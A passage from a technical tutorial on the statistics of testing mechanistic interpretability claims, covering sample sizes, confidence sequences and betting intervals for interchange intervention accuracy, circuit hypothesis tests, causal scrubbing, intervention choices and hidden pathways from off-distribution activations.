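If about 22% of swaps fail, ten randomly chosen swaps will still all pass about 8% of the time. If only one of N swaps fails, a researcher who runs n different swaps chosen at random finds it with probability n/N, so a 95% chance of finding it requires running 95% of the swaps. For a sentence template with 10²⁰ possible swaps, that is 9.5 × 10¹⁹ swaps. Random samples are much more useful for testing weaker claims, such as that fewer than 1% of swaps fail.

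### How many tests a claim about the failure rate needs

If a share p of swaps fail, n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this drops below 5% at n = 299. A researcher who plans 299 tests in advance and sees no failure can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The 95% describes the procedure, which will lead to this claim wrongly at most one time in 20 if the true failure rate is 1% or more. At the same confidence level, n tests without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n.

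The total number of swaps doesn't appear in this calculation, so 299 tests establish as much about the failure rate among 10²⁰ swaps as among a million. But with 10²⁰ swaps, a failure rate just under 1% would mean almost 10¹⁸ failing swaps.

Most trained networks fail some tests, and then a researcher wants to know how close the observed score is to the true one. Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer for any average of independent scores between 0 and 1. To be within ε of the true average with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to run

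**n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)**

tests. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. An error of at most five percentage points then takes 738 tests, and an error of at most one point takes about 18,450. Halving the error takes four times as many tests.

These numbers are high because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable case, in which half the tests fail. Fewer tests are needed when nearly all of them have the same result. If the true IIA is 90%, about 3,460 tests are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point, using the usual normal approximation. The difference is even larger when no test fails. Hoeffding's inequality then requires almost 15,000 successes to show that the failure rate is below 1%, while the simpler rule requires 299.

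### Why a million crossed pairs are not a million independent tests

Both calculations assume that the tests are independent. In their 2021 study of BERT, Geiger and colleagues paired each of 1,000 examples with every example, including itself, to get a million swaps, so each example took part in 1,999 of them. One unusual example could make all of its swaps fail except the one with itself.

In the earlier example with an IIA of about 90%, 51 of the 1,000 inputs failed in every swap with another input. If those 1,000 are a random sample from a large population in which 5.1% of inputs fail this way, the sample could easily have contained 37 or 65 such inputs instead, giving a score of 92.7% or 87.4%. So even after a million swaps, the score can easily be off by two and a half points, whereas with a million independent tests the error would usually be less than 0.06 points.

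In this example, the million crossed swaps are worth only about 500 independent tests, which is what the researcher would get by splitting the 1,000 inputs into 500 separate pairs. They are worth far more if failures have little to do with individual inputs, but a researcher seldom knows this in advance. For that reason, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, make a cautious assumption. They test circuits on every combination of 1,000 inputs and 1,000 separately drawn replacement inputs, and count the million results as 1,000 independent ones. (The number is 1,000 here and not 500 because they drew different inputs for the two roles.)

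A common way to estimate sampling error is the *bootstrap*, which redraws results at random from those already collected, with repeats, and measures how much the average changes. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) shows that redrawing individual results underestimates the variance of data arranged in rows and columns, because it ignores similarities within each row and column. For 1,000 bases crossed with 1,000 sources, the paper's formulas imply that the estimated error due to differences between bases is about 32 times too small. Researchers can correct this by redrawing whole rows and columns, which here means redrawing inputs instead of base-source pairs.

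If enough inputs are available, drawing a new base and a new source for every test is better. Collecting the source's activations takes one extra run per test, which at most doubles the compute. Crossing is still useful for a clique search, which needs the result for every pair. If the claim concerns only those 1,000 examples, the million swaps are a complete check with no sampling error.

### What goes wrong when researchers look early

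These calculations hold only if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. Suppose they plan 299 tests and see one failure. They work out that 473 tests with at most one failure would also have supported the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, so they run another 174, and all pass. The calculation for 473 tests doesn't apply, because they decided to run the last 174 after seeing the first 299 results.

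Each plan alone has at most a 5% chance of giving false assurance, but using both gives a bad network two chances to pass. A network that fails exactly 1% of swaps has a 5.0% chance of passing at 299 tests and a further 2.6% chance of passing at 473, for a total of 7.6%. The risk grows each additional time the researcher checks whether the network passes. A researcher who recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every test, and keeps testing indefinitely, will eventually get one that excludes the true score.

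Companies that compare two versions of a website have the same problem, because they watch the results as they come in. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, develop a solution that goes back at least to a 1967 paper by Darling and Robbins. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each test, built so that with 95% probability all of them contain the true value. The researcher can therefore stop testing at any time and for any reason. The intervals must be wider than ordinary ones, but as the sample grows 100,000-fold, the best ones in the paper stay within twice the usual width.

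### Certifying a score while watching the results

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a preprint from July 2026, Asiaee applies confidence sequences to interventions on neural networks. The researcher first writes the score as an expectation, the average over everything they might have drawn:

**θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from the inputs and I from the interventions.**

Y is the result of one test and must lie between 0 and 1. For IIA, it is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. For a circuit, it can be the share of the network's behaviour that the circuit restores. Suppose GPT-2 scores the right name 4.0 higher than the wrong one on an ordinary prompt and scores the two equally on an altered prompt. If copying the circuit's activations from the ordinary run into the altered run raises the difference to 3.8, then Y is 3.8/4.0 = 0.95.

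To write the score this way, the researcher must state which inputs and interventions the claim covers. They then draw tests one at a time and update the confidence sequence. As soon as the whole interval lies above a target such as 90%, they can stop and call the score certified. Each test needs a fresh draw from the stated inputs. If the researcher instead draws from a fixed list of 1,000 inputs, the certificate covers only that list.

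The simplest of Asiaee's confidence sequences uses Hoeffding's inequality and divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible sample sizes. The share for sample size n is 6/(π²n²), and these shares add up to 1. At 1,000 tests, the resulting interval is ±9.5 percentage points, compared with ±4.3 for a researcher who planned 1,000 tests and checked the results only once.

### Betting against a candidate score

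A second kind of interval comes from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. For every possible failure rate m, the researcher plays an imaginary game that starts with one unit of money. Before each test they choose a bet λ, and afterwards they multiply their money by

**1 + λ(B − m),**

where B is 1 if the test failed and 0 if it passed. If the true failure rate is m, the game is fair, because the multiplier averages 1 whatever the bet. A player who can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever turning one unit into 20 in a fair game. So if the money reaches 20, the researcher can rule out m as the failure rate. The rates they haven't ruled out form the confidence interval, which stays valid however often they look.

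Suppose the researcher wants to rule out a failure rate of 10% and bets λ = −0.5 each time. Each pass multiplies the money by 1.05, and each failure multiplies it by 0.55. After 62 passes in a row, the money is 1.05⁶², or about 20.6. One failure cancels the gains from about 12 passes.

If the researcher made the largest bet that can't lead to debt, each pass would multiply the money by 1/0.9 and 29 passes would be enough, but a single failure would leave nothing. This is the same as the zero-failure rule, which takes 29 tests to rule out a 10% failure rate. With a smaller bet, the researcher needs more passes but can recover from failures.

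Asiaee adjusts the bet according to past results and never lets it exceed 0.5 in either direction. We can see what this costs from a network that he compares with an unchanged copy of itself, so that no test can fail:

| Target score | Zero-failure rule | Betting | Asiaee's Hoeffding sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 tests | 64 tests | 889 tests |
| 95% | 59 tests | 125 tests | 4,172 tests |

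### The certification results

Asiaee's first experiment uses a network that classifies MNIST digits with over 98% accuracy. He shrinks its second hidden layer from 512 units to a smaller number, either by removing units or by merging them, and treats the smaller network as the high-level model. Each test swaps every remaining unit with a probability of 10%, taking the new values from another image, and checks whether the two networks still give the same answer. These are the numbers of tests needed to certify an IIA of 90%:

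| Smaller network | Estimated IIA | Betting | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 units, least variable ones removed | 99.0% | 64 | 1,141 |
| 256 units, others merged | 98.4% | 93 | 1,219 |
| 128 units, others merged | 95.6% | 131 | 3,393 |
| 256 units, random ones removed | 95.4% | 249 | 3,549 |
| 64 units, others merged | 92.9% | 1,813 | over 10,000 |
| 128 units, least variable ones removed | 91.7% | 4,725 | over 10,000 |

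The network in the top row took 64 tests, the same number as the unchanged copy, so this is about the fewest the method can use. The number of tests needed rises steeply as the true score approaches the target, and it also comes to depend heavily on chance. The network in the bottom row took 4,725 tests here, but the median in five other runs was 1,217. All these results are for one rate of swapping, and none of the smaller networks reached 90% when Asiaee swapped half the units.

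His second experiment tests several circuits to measure how much of GPT-2's behaviour on indirect object identification (IOI) they restore. A circuit of 13 attention heads restores an estimated 97.2%. Betting needed 102 tests to certify that this circuit restores at least 90%, and 357 to certify 95%. The Hoeffding sequence needed 1,875 tests for 90% and hadn't certified 95% by the limit of 2,000.

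Asiaee puts the saving from betting at 10 to 30 times relative to his Hoeffding sequence. The saving is real, but the Hoeffding sequence is a weak baseline because it does not account for how little the results vary, and it spreads the permitted error over sample sizes in a simple but wasteful way. A researcher willing to fix the number of tests in advance can do better than with either method.

Asiaee also checked how often the intervals contain the true score, which he estimated from 100,000 tests on one of the smaller MNIST networks. He reports that the betting intervals contained it in 93.0% to 100% of runs. The 93.0% is for intervals with a nominal level of 90% in the hardest setting, where he checked the interval after every ten tests and stopped as soon as it excluded a value chosen beforehand. In the same setting, the 95% intervals contained the true score in 96.6% of 500 runs and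 the 99% intervals in 99.2%. The Hoeffding intervals contained it in every run, so they are wider than they need to be.

### Comparing two explanations, or choosing among many

To compare two explanations, a researcher should run both on the same inputs and interventions and look at the difference on each test. Suppose one explanation passes 91% of tests and the other 89%, and their results differ on only 4%. Most of the variation between tests affects both explanations equally, so it cancels out in the difference. If each explanation were tested on a separate sample, the researcher would need about 4.5 times as many tests of each to estimate the difference with the same precision.

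The choice of confidence interval can change the conclusion. In one of Asiaee's paired comparisons, merging units and removing them at random differed by 3.3 percentage points. The Hoeffding interval was ±6.7 points, so it didn't show that either method was better. The betting interval was ±1.6 points, which excluded zero.

Testing many candidate alignments and reporting only the best tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose a researcher tries 100 alignments, each with a true IIA of 80%, and runs 200 tests on each. The best will typically score about 87% by luck. An ordinary 95% interval around that score would probably exclude the true value, because the researcher chose the alignment for its high score.

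The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, so a researcher who tests them all would allow each interval a 5%/144, or about 0.035%, chance of being wrong. All the intervals, including the one for the selected head, are then correct with probability at least 95%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of error of one percentage point then requires about 43,300 tests per head instead of about 18,450. This is only 2.3 times as many tests per head for 144 times as many candidates, but the researcher has to run them for every head.

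The correction works only if the researcher counts everything they tried, including alignments they abandoned early. Asiaee recommends publishing the corrected intervals next to the uncorrected scores so readers can see how much the selection matters.

### A certified score may still miss the mechanism

Asiaee says that his procedure estimates a chosen score and doesn't show that the score captures the mechanism. In his IOI results, for example, a circuit of only three heads restores an estimated 96.4% of the behaviour, and betting certified it at 90% after 110 tests, almost as quickly as the 13-head circuit. Both certificates can be correct, but they don't show whether the other ten heads belong to the mechanism, and more tests would only make the two scores more precise. Similarly, the trivial algorithm for addition, which predicts that every swap gives the source's answer, could be certified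 very quickly.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, test more specific claims about circuits. A hypothesis test starts from a *null hypothesis* and rejects it if the data would be sufficiently unlikely were it true, here with a limit of 5%. They test whether a circuit has three ideal properties:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better on a random input. The test allows the circuit's chance to be anywhere from 40% to 60%.
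- *Independence*: after the researcher removes the circuit, the rest of the model's performance is unrelated to the full model's.
- *Minimality*: the circuit has no unnecessary connections. The test adds random paths to the circuit, assumes they are useless, and compares the effect of removing one of their connections with the effect of removing one of the circuit's own.

Shi and colleagues applied these tests to six published circuits. Researchers found four of them in trained models. The other two are synthetic and come from models that a program built to carry out a known algorithm.

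| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both synthetic circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (supplying a later year) | fail | fail | fail |
| Docstring (naming a Python function's next argument) | fail | fail | unclear |

The docstring entry is unclear because the paper's main results list the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections have a significant effect.

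In all three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has the ideal property, so a circuit passes unless there is enough evidence against it. A small sample therefore makes it easier to pass. The IOI circuit did better than the model on 24% of inputs, which is clearly outside the permitted range. But if Shi and colleagues had used ten inputs and the circuit had done better on two of them, the p-value would have been 0.18 and the circuit would have passed. The *p-value* is the largest probability of data at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. With 24 out of 100, the circuit would have failed. The Bonferroni correction in the minimality test also makes it easier for the circuit to pass, since it requires stronger evidence before calling any connection unnecessary.

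Asiaee's certificates instead require positive evidence that an explanation holds, so a small sample, which gives a wide interval, produces no certificate. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real defect. This matters little for the failures in the table, but it makes a pass hard to interpret. The induction circuit's pass on independence could mean that nothing relevant remains outside the circuit, or that the sample was too small to detect what does.

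Two further tests by Shi and colleagues do require positive evidence. *Sufficiency* tests whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than random circuits do, and *partial necessity* tests whether removing it does more damage than removing random ones. With 100 random circuits, a candidate has to beat at least 96 to show that it would beat more than 90% of all such circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed the sufficiency test even against random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits with 30%. The IOI circuit is therefore far better than chance, although it fails every ideal test.

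The equivalence test measures how often a circuit does worse than the model, not by how much. A circuit that restored exactly 97% of the behaviour on every prompt would do slightly worse every time, so it would fail the test as badly as possible. One IOI circuit can therefore restore 97% of the behaviour in Asiaee's experiment while another fails the equivalence test. The size of the shortfall is more useful to someone who needs a good approximation.

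Méloux and colleagues point out that these tests all take the circuit as given. They examined whether a different sample would have led researchers to a different circuit. They resampled each dataset 100 times with the bootstrap, searched for a circuit each time, and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 0.561, which for two circuits with 100 connections each means about 72 in common.

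New datasets from the same source gave an average of 0.79, or about 88 connections in common, so the bootstrap may exaggerate how much a circuit depends on the sample. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Even if a circuit below that level has a precisely measured score, another sample of the same size might have produced a noticeably different circuit.

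## How the choice of interventions changes the score

A larger sample narrows the interval around a score, but only for the intervention distribution the researcher sampled from. Two researchers who use different distributions are estimating different quantities, so their scores can still differ however many tests they run.

The first AND network shows how far apart the numbers can be. We already have the results of all 32 tests, so sampling error plays no part. The table sorts the tests by the algorithm's answer on the base before the swap and its answer afterwards:

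| Answer before | Answer after | Tests | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 4 | 2 |
| true | false | 4 | 4 |
| false | true | 4 | 0 |
| false | false | 20 | 20 |

For V₁, the algorithm outputs true after a swap if the source's first input and the base's second input are both true. Two sources and two bases qualify, so four of the 16 tests end in true. In two of these four, the base is (T, T), so the output was already true. In the other two, it changes from false to true. Another two tests start from (T, T) and bring in a false first input, which changes the output from true to false. The remaining ten are false before and after. V₂ gives the same counts, so the totals are twice these. The network outputs true only when (T, T) is both base and source, so for each variable it passes one test in the first row, none in the third, and every test in the other two.

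Three reasonable intervention distributions now give three scores:

- Over all tests, the network passes 26 of 32, or 81.25%.
- Over impactful interventions, which are the second and third rows, it passes 4 of 8, or 50%.
- Over tests where the algorithm outputs true, which are the first and third rows, it passes 2 of 8, or 25%.

Someone who only wants to turn a false answer into a true one would look just at the third row, where the score is zero. None of these figures is more correct than the others, because they measure different things about the same network. Publishing all four rows lets readers work out the score for any mixture they care about.

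### Swapping more of the network at once

Asiaee found a similar spread in trained networks. His MNIST certificates were for a 10% chance of swapping each unit, and he points out that changing this rate changes the claim. The table sets those scores beside the ones for a 50% rate:

| Smaller network | 10% swap rate | 50% swap rate |
|---|---|---|
| 256 units, least variable ones removed | 99.0% | 68.9% |
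| 256 units, others merged | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| 256 units, random ones removed | 95.4% | 52.1% |
| 128 units, others merged | 95.6% | 48.3% |
| 128 units, least variable ones removed | 91.7% | 49.3% |
| 64 units, others merged | 92.9% | 46.2% |

Every score falls below 70% at the higher rate, and the gap between the methods changes too. With 256 units left, removing the least variable units beats merging by only 0.6 points at the lower rate but by 13 points at the higher one. With 128 units left, merging leads by about four points at the lower rate, but the two methods are too close to tell apart at the higher one.

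When 256 units remain, a test at the lower rate replaces about 26 of them. The network probably still outputs the base image's digit in most of these tests, so the smaller and larger networks agree for much the same reason that they agree on ordinary images. At the higher rate, half of the state comes from one image and half from another. This test is harder, but it's less clear why anyone would need to predict the result.

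The measure of agreement also matters at the higher swap rate. Asiaee compared exact matches with two measures that use the networks' raw outputs. One was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and which he capped at 1. At swap rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, all the measures gave scores between 94% and 99%, with overlapping intervals. At 50%, exact matching gave 67.4% and the divergence gave 57.8%, and their intervals didn't overlap. The scores can differ because exact matching counts only wrong answers, while the divergence also penalises right answers given with different confidence. With a cutoff of 60%, the explanation would pass on exact matching but fail on the divergence.

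### Choosing the pairs of inputs

When researchers draw the base and source at random, the algorithm may predict no change in most of the tests. Drawing only impactful pairs, for which the algorithm predicts a change, keeps the other tests from inflating the score. For the AND algorithm, an alignment with neurons that do nothing scores 75% over all 32 tests but zero over the eight impactful ones, on which the AND network scores 50%.

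Testing only impactful pairs misses a different kind of error, though. Suppose a researcher aligns V₁ with a location that actually carries the whole answer, so a swap always makes the network output its answer for the source. This location fails four of the 16 tests of V₁, but impactful tests alone would reveal only one of the failures. In the other three, the swap should leave the answer unchanged. With the base (T, F) and the source (T, T), for example, the answer should remain false, but the network outputs true.

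A second choice is how much the two inputs should differ. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the variable under test. It pairs a prompt such as "The keys near the cabinet", which a plural verb should follow, with its singular version, "The key near the cabinet". Minimal pairs like these make a failure easier to interpret because only one thing has changed.

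They also make some explanations impossible to tell apart. If the base and source differ only in the first input, then setting V₁ to its source value makes the algorithm's answer equal to its ordinary answer on the source. The location that carries the source's whole answer therefore passes every minimal test of V₁. To expose it, a researcher needs a source that differs from the base in the second input as well. (The AND network itself passes six of its eight minimal tests.)

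Unrelated sources separate more hypotheses than minimal pairs do, but a failed test could be due to any of the many differences between the two inputs. A sensible design would use minimal pairs to find where a variable might be, then unrelated sources to check what else that location carries.

### Choosing the replacement value

Researchers who test circuits don't always replace an activation with its value on another input. They also use zero, the activation's average over many inputs, its own value plus random noise, or a constant that they choose by optimisation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value among the choices that affect results and that researchers often leave implicit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes the same point about circuits in its title. (The choice can also change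 which circuit a search finds.)

The AND network is small enough to compare these options by hand. Suppose someone claims that h₂ alone is sufficient and tests this by replacing h₁ in every run. The average of h₁ over the four inputs is (0.50 + 0.45 + 0.05 + 0)/4 = 0.25.

| What replaces h₁ | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Zero | 75% |
| Its average, 0.25 | 75% |
| Its value on a random input | 81.25% |
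| Its own value plus noise of up to ±0.1 | 93.75% |
| Its own value plus noise of up to ±0.04 | 100% |
| The constant 0.47 | 100% |

Zero and the average fail on (T, T) because h₂ is only 0.55 there, and cancelling the bias takes at least 0.45 more. The value from a random input is large enough only if that input is also (T, T), which happens a quarter of the time. The noise in the table is equally likely to take any value in its range, and the result for noise depends entirely on how much the researcher adds.

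In the last row, h₁ is fixed at 0.47 and the output is 0.02 on (T, T) and −0.03 on (F, T), so the network, surprisingly, gets all four inputs right without any information from h₁. This works because h₂ is slightly larger on (T, T) than on (F, T), and 0.47 puts the threshold between the two cases. h₂ is therefore sufficient in the sense that it contains enough information to give the answer, but the network can use that information only if something supplies the right constant. Setting h₁ to zero or its average tests whether the network works when that constant is missing or wrong, while the optimised value tests whether h₂ contains the information at all.

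### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed *causal scrubbing*, a method that makes only the replacements that should leave the output unchanged if the hypothesis is true. In an example from *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, a component is supposed to detect whether the input is even, so a researcher can replace its activation on one even input with its activation on any other.

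The procedure, which Geiger and colleagues describe as intervening on every connection in the network, has five steps:

1. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small causal model and states which parts of the network correspond to its variables.
2. For a base input, a program goes through the network's connections, starting at the output and working backwards.
3. If the hypothesis omits a connection, the program replaces the value it carries with the value on a randomly drawn input.
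4. If the hypothesis includes the connection, the program also draws a random input, but keeps it only if the relevant high-level variable has the same value there as on the base. Otherwise it draws again.
5. The researcher compares the network's average performance under these replacements with its ordinary performance.

This test correctly detects a problem when applied to the AND network. The hypothesis is that h₁ carries the first input and h₂ carries the second. It omits the two connections with weight 0.05, so the test feeds them random inputs. On the base (T, T), the network then outputs true only if both random inputs are true, which has probability 1/4. On the other three bases, the output stays false, as it should. Accuracy therefore falls from 100% to (1/4 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 81.25%. This equals the IIA because both tests make every combination of the four values of h₁ and the four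 values of h₂ equally likely.

The program treats each path through the network separately. If one component feeds two others, it can pass its value on one input to the first and its value on another input to the second, which an ordinary interchange intervention can't do. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives this separate treatment of paths as the reason the method is impractical for even moderately complex hypotheses. The number of paths can grow exponentially, and each needs its own partial run. A network that splits into two routes and rejoins 20 times in a row has 2²⁰ paths, or about a million.

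Causal scrubbing runs fewer kinds of swap than a full test of causal abstraction, but it creates some combinations that ordinary swaps never produce. I'd therefore also be cautious about the ranking in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review that calls causal scrubbing the most permissive of three related methods.

A false hypothesis can still pass in at least three ways. The simplest is by assigning too much information to each component, because the more it assigns, the less this method tests it. If the hypothesis for the AND network is that h₁ and h₂ each carry both inputs in full, the only input that agrees with the base is the base itself. Every replacement then leaves the activation unchanged, so the score is perfect even if the hypothesis is wrong about how the network combines h₁ and h₂.

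Errors can also cancel, because the method compares averages. Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right answer on one input and 0.5 on another, and both become 0.7 after the replacements. The average is still 0.7, although the network now behaves differently on both inputs. Comparing the results input by input would reveal these changes.

Third, the choice of interventions can hide an error about what a component stores. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses an example by Scheurer and colleagues in which a node stores 1/x₀ but one candidate interpretation assigns it x₀. All inputs are positive, so two inputs with the same x₀ also have the same 1/x₀, and the permitted replacements change nothing. Causal scrubbing therefore gives both this interpretation and the correct one a perfect score.

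How serious this is depends on how literally we read the hypothesis. A network could multiply x₀ by x₁ by storing 1/x₀ and dividing x₁ by it. An ordinary interchange intervention wouldn't expose this either, since bringing in 1/x₀ from a source input gives the product that the algorithm predicts. The hypothesis is true if it claims that the node determines x₀ and that the output depends on x₀ as a product would. It is false only if it is also meant to describe the arithmetic the network performs.

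### Should researchers test states that no input produces?

Swapping part of a network's state with part of another usually produces a state that the network never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) explain why geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of the rightmost point with the second coordinate of the topmost point gives a state r√2, or about 1.41r, from the centre, which is outside the disc. Enough swaps will also produce a state outside any other shape, unless the natural states fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

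Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common techniques shift the internal states of real models from natural ones: adding the average difference between two classes to an activation, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which uses optimisation to find the subspace to swap. All three produced states that differed from natural states by more than natural states differ among themselves. Grant and colleagues stress that this difference doesn't by itself make the conclusions of such studies wrong.

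The main argument for testing unnatural states is that the algorithm makes predictions about them. The claim that h₁ carries the first input's truth value separately from h₂ is about what happens when someone changes h₁ but not h₂. In the AND network, the four natural states have four different values of h₁ and four of h₂, so a swap gives a natural state only if the base and source are the same. If we allowed only natural states, eight of the 32 tests would remain. The network would pass all eight, but they are ordinary runs, which test only behaviour. Anyone who plans to edit the network also needs to know what happens in unnatural states.

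The argument against is that an unnatural state can activate a mechanism the network never otherwise uses. Grant and colleagues construct an example with a state of four numbers that feeds three units. Each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, and the network answers A if the total is above zero and B otherwise. There are two natural states for each answer. The researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the difference between the two class averages:

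| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, first case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first case, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second case, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

Both interventions succeed, so the score is 100%. But in the first, the answer changes only because of unit 3, which is zero in every natural state. That success is therefore no evidence of how the network normally arrives at A. Grant and colleagues call this a *hidden pathway*.

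Unit 3 can also change the network's behaviour in ways the test doesn't detect. In an extended version of the example, a separate signal from the context pushes the network towards a third answer, C. Normally the network can't answer C unless this signal exceeds 1, but after the intervention 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only contexts with a weak signal would see the expected answer A each time. Finding every such problem would require testing every context, which isn't feasible.

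Other departures from natural states are harmless. If later layers do not use some direction in the activations, changing the activations along it does not affect the output. If later layers use only the sign of a number, a swap that changes 2 to 5 does not affect the output, even if 5 never normally occurs alongside the rest of the state.

### Can researchers detect a success through the wrong mechanism?

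One precaution is to measure how far each swapped state lies from the natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports this check for Gemma 3, a Google language model. At one layer, the patched activations at two neighbouring token positions were equally similar to the undisturbed ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.999 (1 means the same direction). Patching the first position recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, and patching the second recovered none. General disruption is therefore unlikely to explain the effect, but the check doesn't rule out a hidden pathway that only the first position activates.

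Liu and Chen tested whether distance can identify such cases. In a real model nobody knows which successes come from the wrong mechanism, so they planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 and three larger models. Each planted unit activates only if its input exceeds, by a small margin, the highest value that input takes on any benchmark prompt. The models therefore behave as before on those prompts. Liu and Chen labeled each intervention by rerunning it with the planted units disabled. If it had succeeded before but now failed, it had worked through the wrong mechanism.

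The experiments covered about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and choosing "he" or "she". Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random success produced by the wrong mechanism as more suspicious than a random genuine success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two standard measures of distance from the natural states scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, and never above 0.62 on either task. On the pronoun task, successes that came through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to the natural states than genuine successes were. A small distance is therefore poor evidence that an intervention worked in the normal way.

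Liu and Chen's own detector forces every neuron later in the network to stay within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed single neurons outside their usual ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version helped in some of these cases, but nothing worked reliably in all of them.

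Liu and Chen's results on DAS are the most worrying for IIA, because DAS chooses the subspace that makes swaps succeed. They trained DAS on the pronoun task, using models with planted pathways of the detectable kind. In 81% to 100% of the successful swaps, most of the decision came from those pathways. A search for the highest score can therefore find a hidden pathway rather than the real mechanism. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of successes that relied mostly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

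However, these pathways were artificial, and Liu and Chen designed them to be within reach of an intervention. In unmodified GPT-2 and in the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. They found more candidates in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on the verb task showed such dependence, but they had deliberately barred that search from the directions that carry the real signal. The low figures are reassuring about the kind of pathway the detector can see, but they provide little evidence about unusual combinations of ordinary values.

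Researchers can also try to keep swapped states close to natural ones from the start. Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training that pulls each swapped state towards the average of natural states with the intended variable values. In the Alpaca price experiment, a small penalty made the swapped states more natural without lowering the IIA. In an artificial task, subspaces that produced more natural states also transferred better to new classes. But the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful departures from natural states, and Grant and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

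I think which side is right depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is about how the network normally reaches its answers, a success through a hidden pathway is a false positive, and researchers should report results from unnatural states separately. A claim about what an edit will do has to account for the hidden pathway, so the test should include it.

### Abstractions that are robust to a change of distribution

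Since the score depends on a distribution, one might look for an explanation that holds up under many distributions at once. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, develop a method of this kind. They study causal models with random noise, in which each variable depends on its causes plus a disturbance from outside. Their method learns a translation T from the low-level variables to the high-level ones, by solving

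**minimise over T: the largest value, over noise distributions ρ within distance ε of the observed one, of the average error over interventions.**

The distance is the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. With ε = 0, the method fits only the observed noise. A larger ε protects against larger shifts but usually reduces accuracy somewhat when there is no shift. Felekis and colleagues saw this loss in their simple linear examples, where the non-robust method was slightly better on clean data and became worse as they corrupted more of it.

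The method makes the translation robust to changes in the noise but not to changes in the interventions, because it only averages over interventions under one fixed distribution. It also assumes that researchers already know which low-level intervention matches which high-level one. Felekis and colleagues deliberately made some of these matches wrong in a simulation of lung cancer diagnosis. With the theoretically recommended ε, the method had an error of 459, compared with 306 for the non-robust method. The error fell to 304 only when they picked the best ε after seeing the results.

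They also haven't applied the method to the internal mechanism of a neural network. In the closest case, it learns to predict 64 numbers that a pre-trained network computes from each coloured MNIST image. With heavily corrupted images, the recommended ε gave an error of 215, compared with 471 for the best competing method. But the network only supplies the high-level variables, and nobody proposes an algorithm for its hidden layers. The method also needs a known causal graph for both models, and a network's graph is known exactly. However, the method is limited to linear translations, which may not be enough for a network.

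For a change in the interventions themselves, a simple bound is available. If a new distribution makes no test more than k times as likely as before, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of k. The new score is therefore at least

**1 − k × (1 − old score).**

If a new distribution makes each test at most k times as likely, the score is at least 1 − k × the original failure rate. For the AND network with k = 2, this minimum is 1 − 2 × 18.75% = 62.5%, which is the score if all six failing tests become twice as likely. With k = 10, an explanation with an IIA of 99% is still right at least 90% of the time, but the score of one with an IIA of 90% could fall to zero.

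## Rare failures that an average conceals

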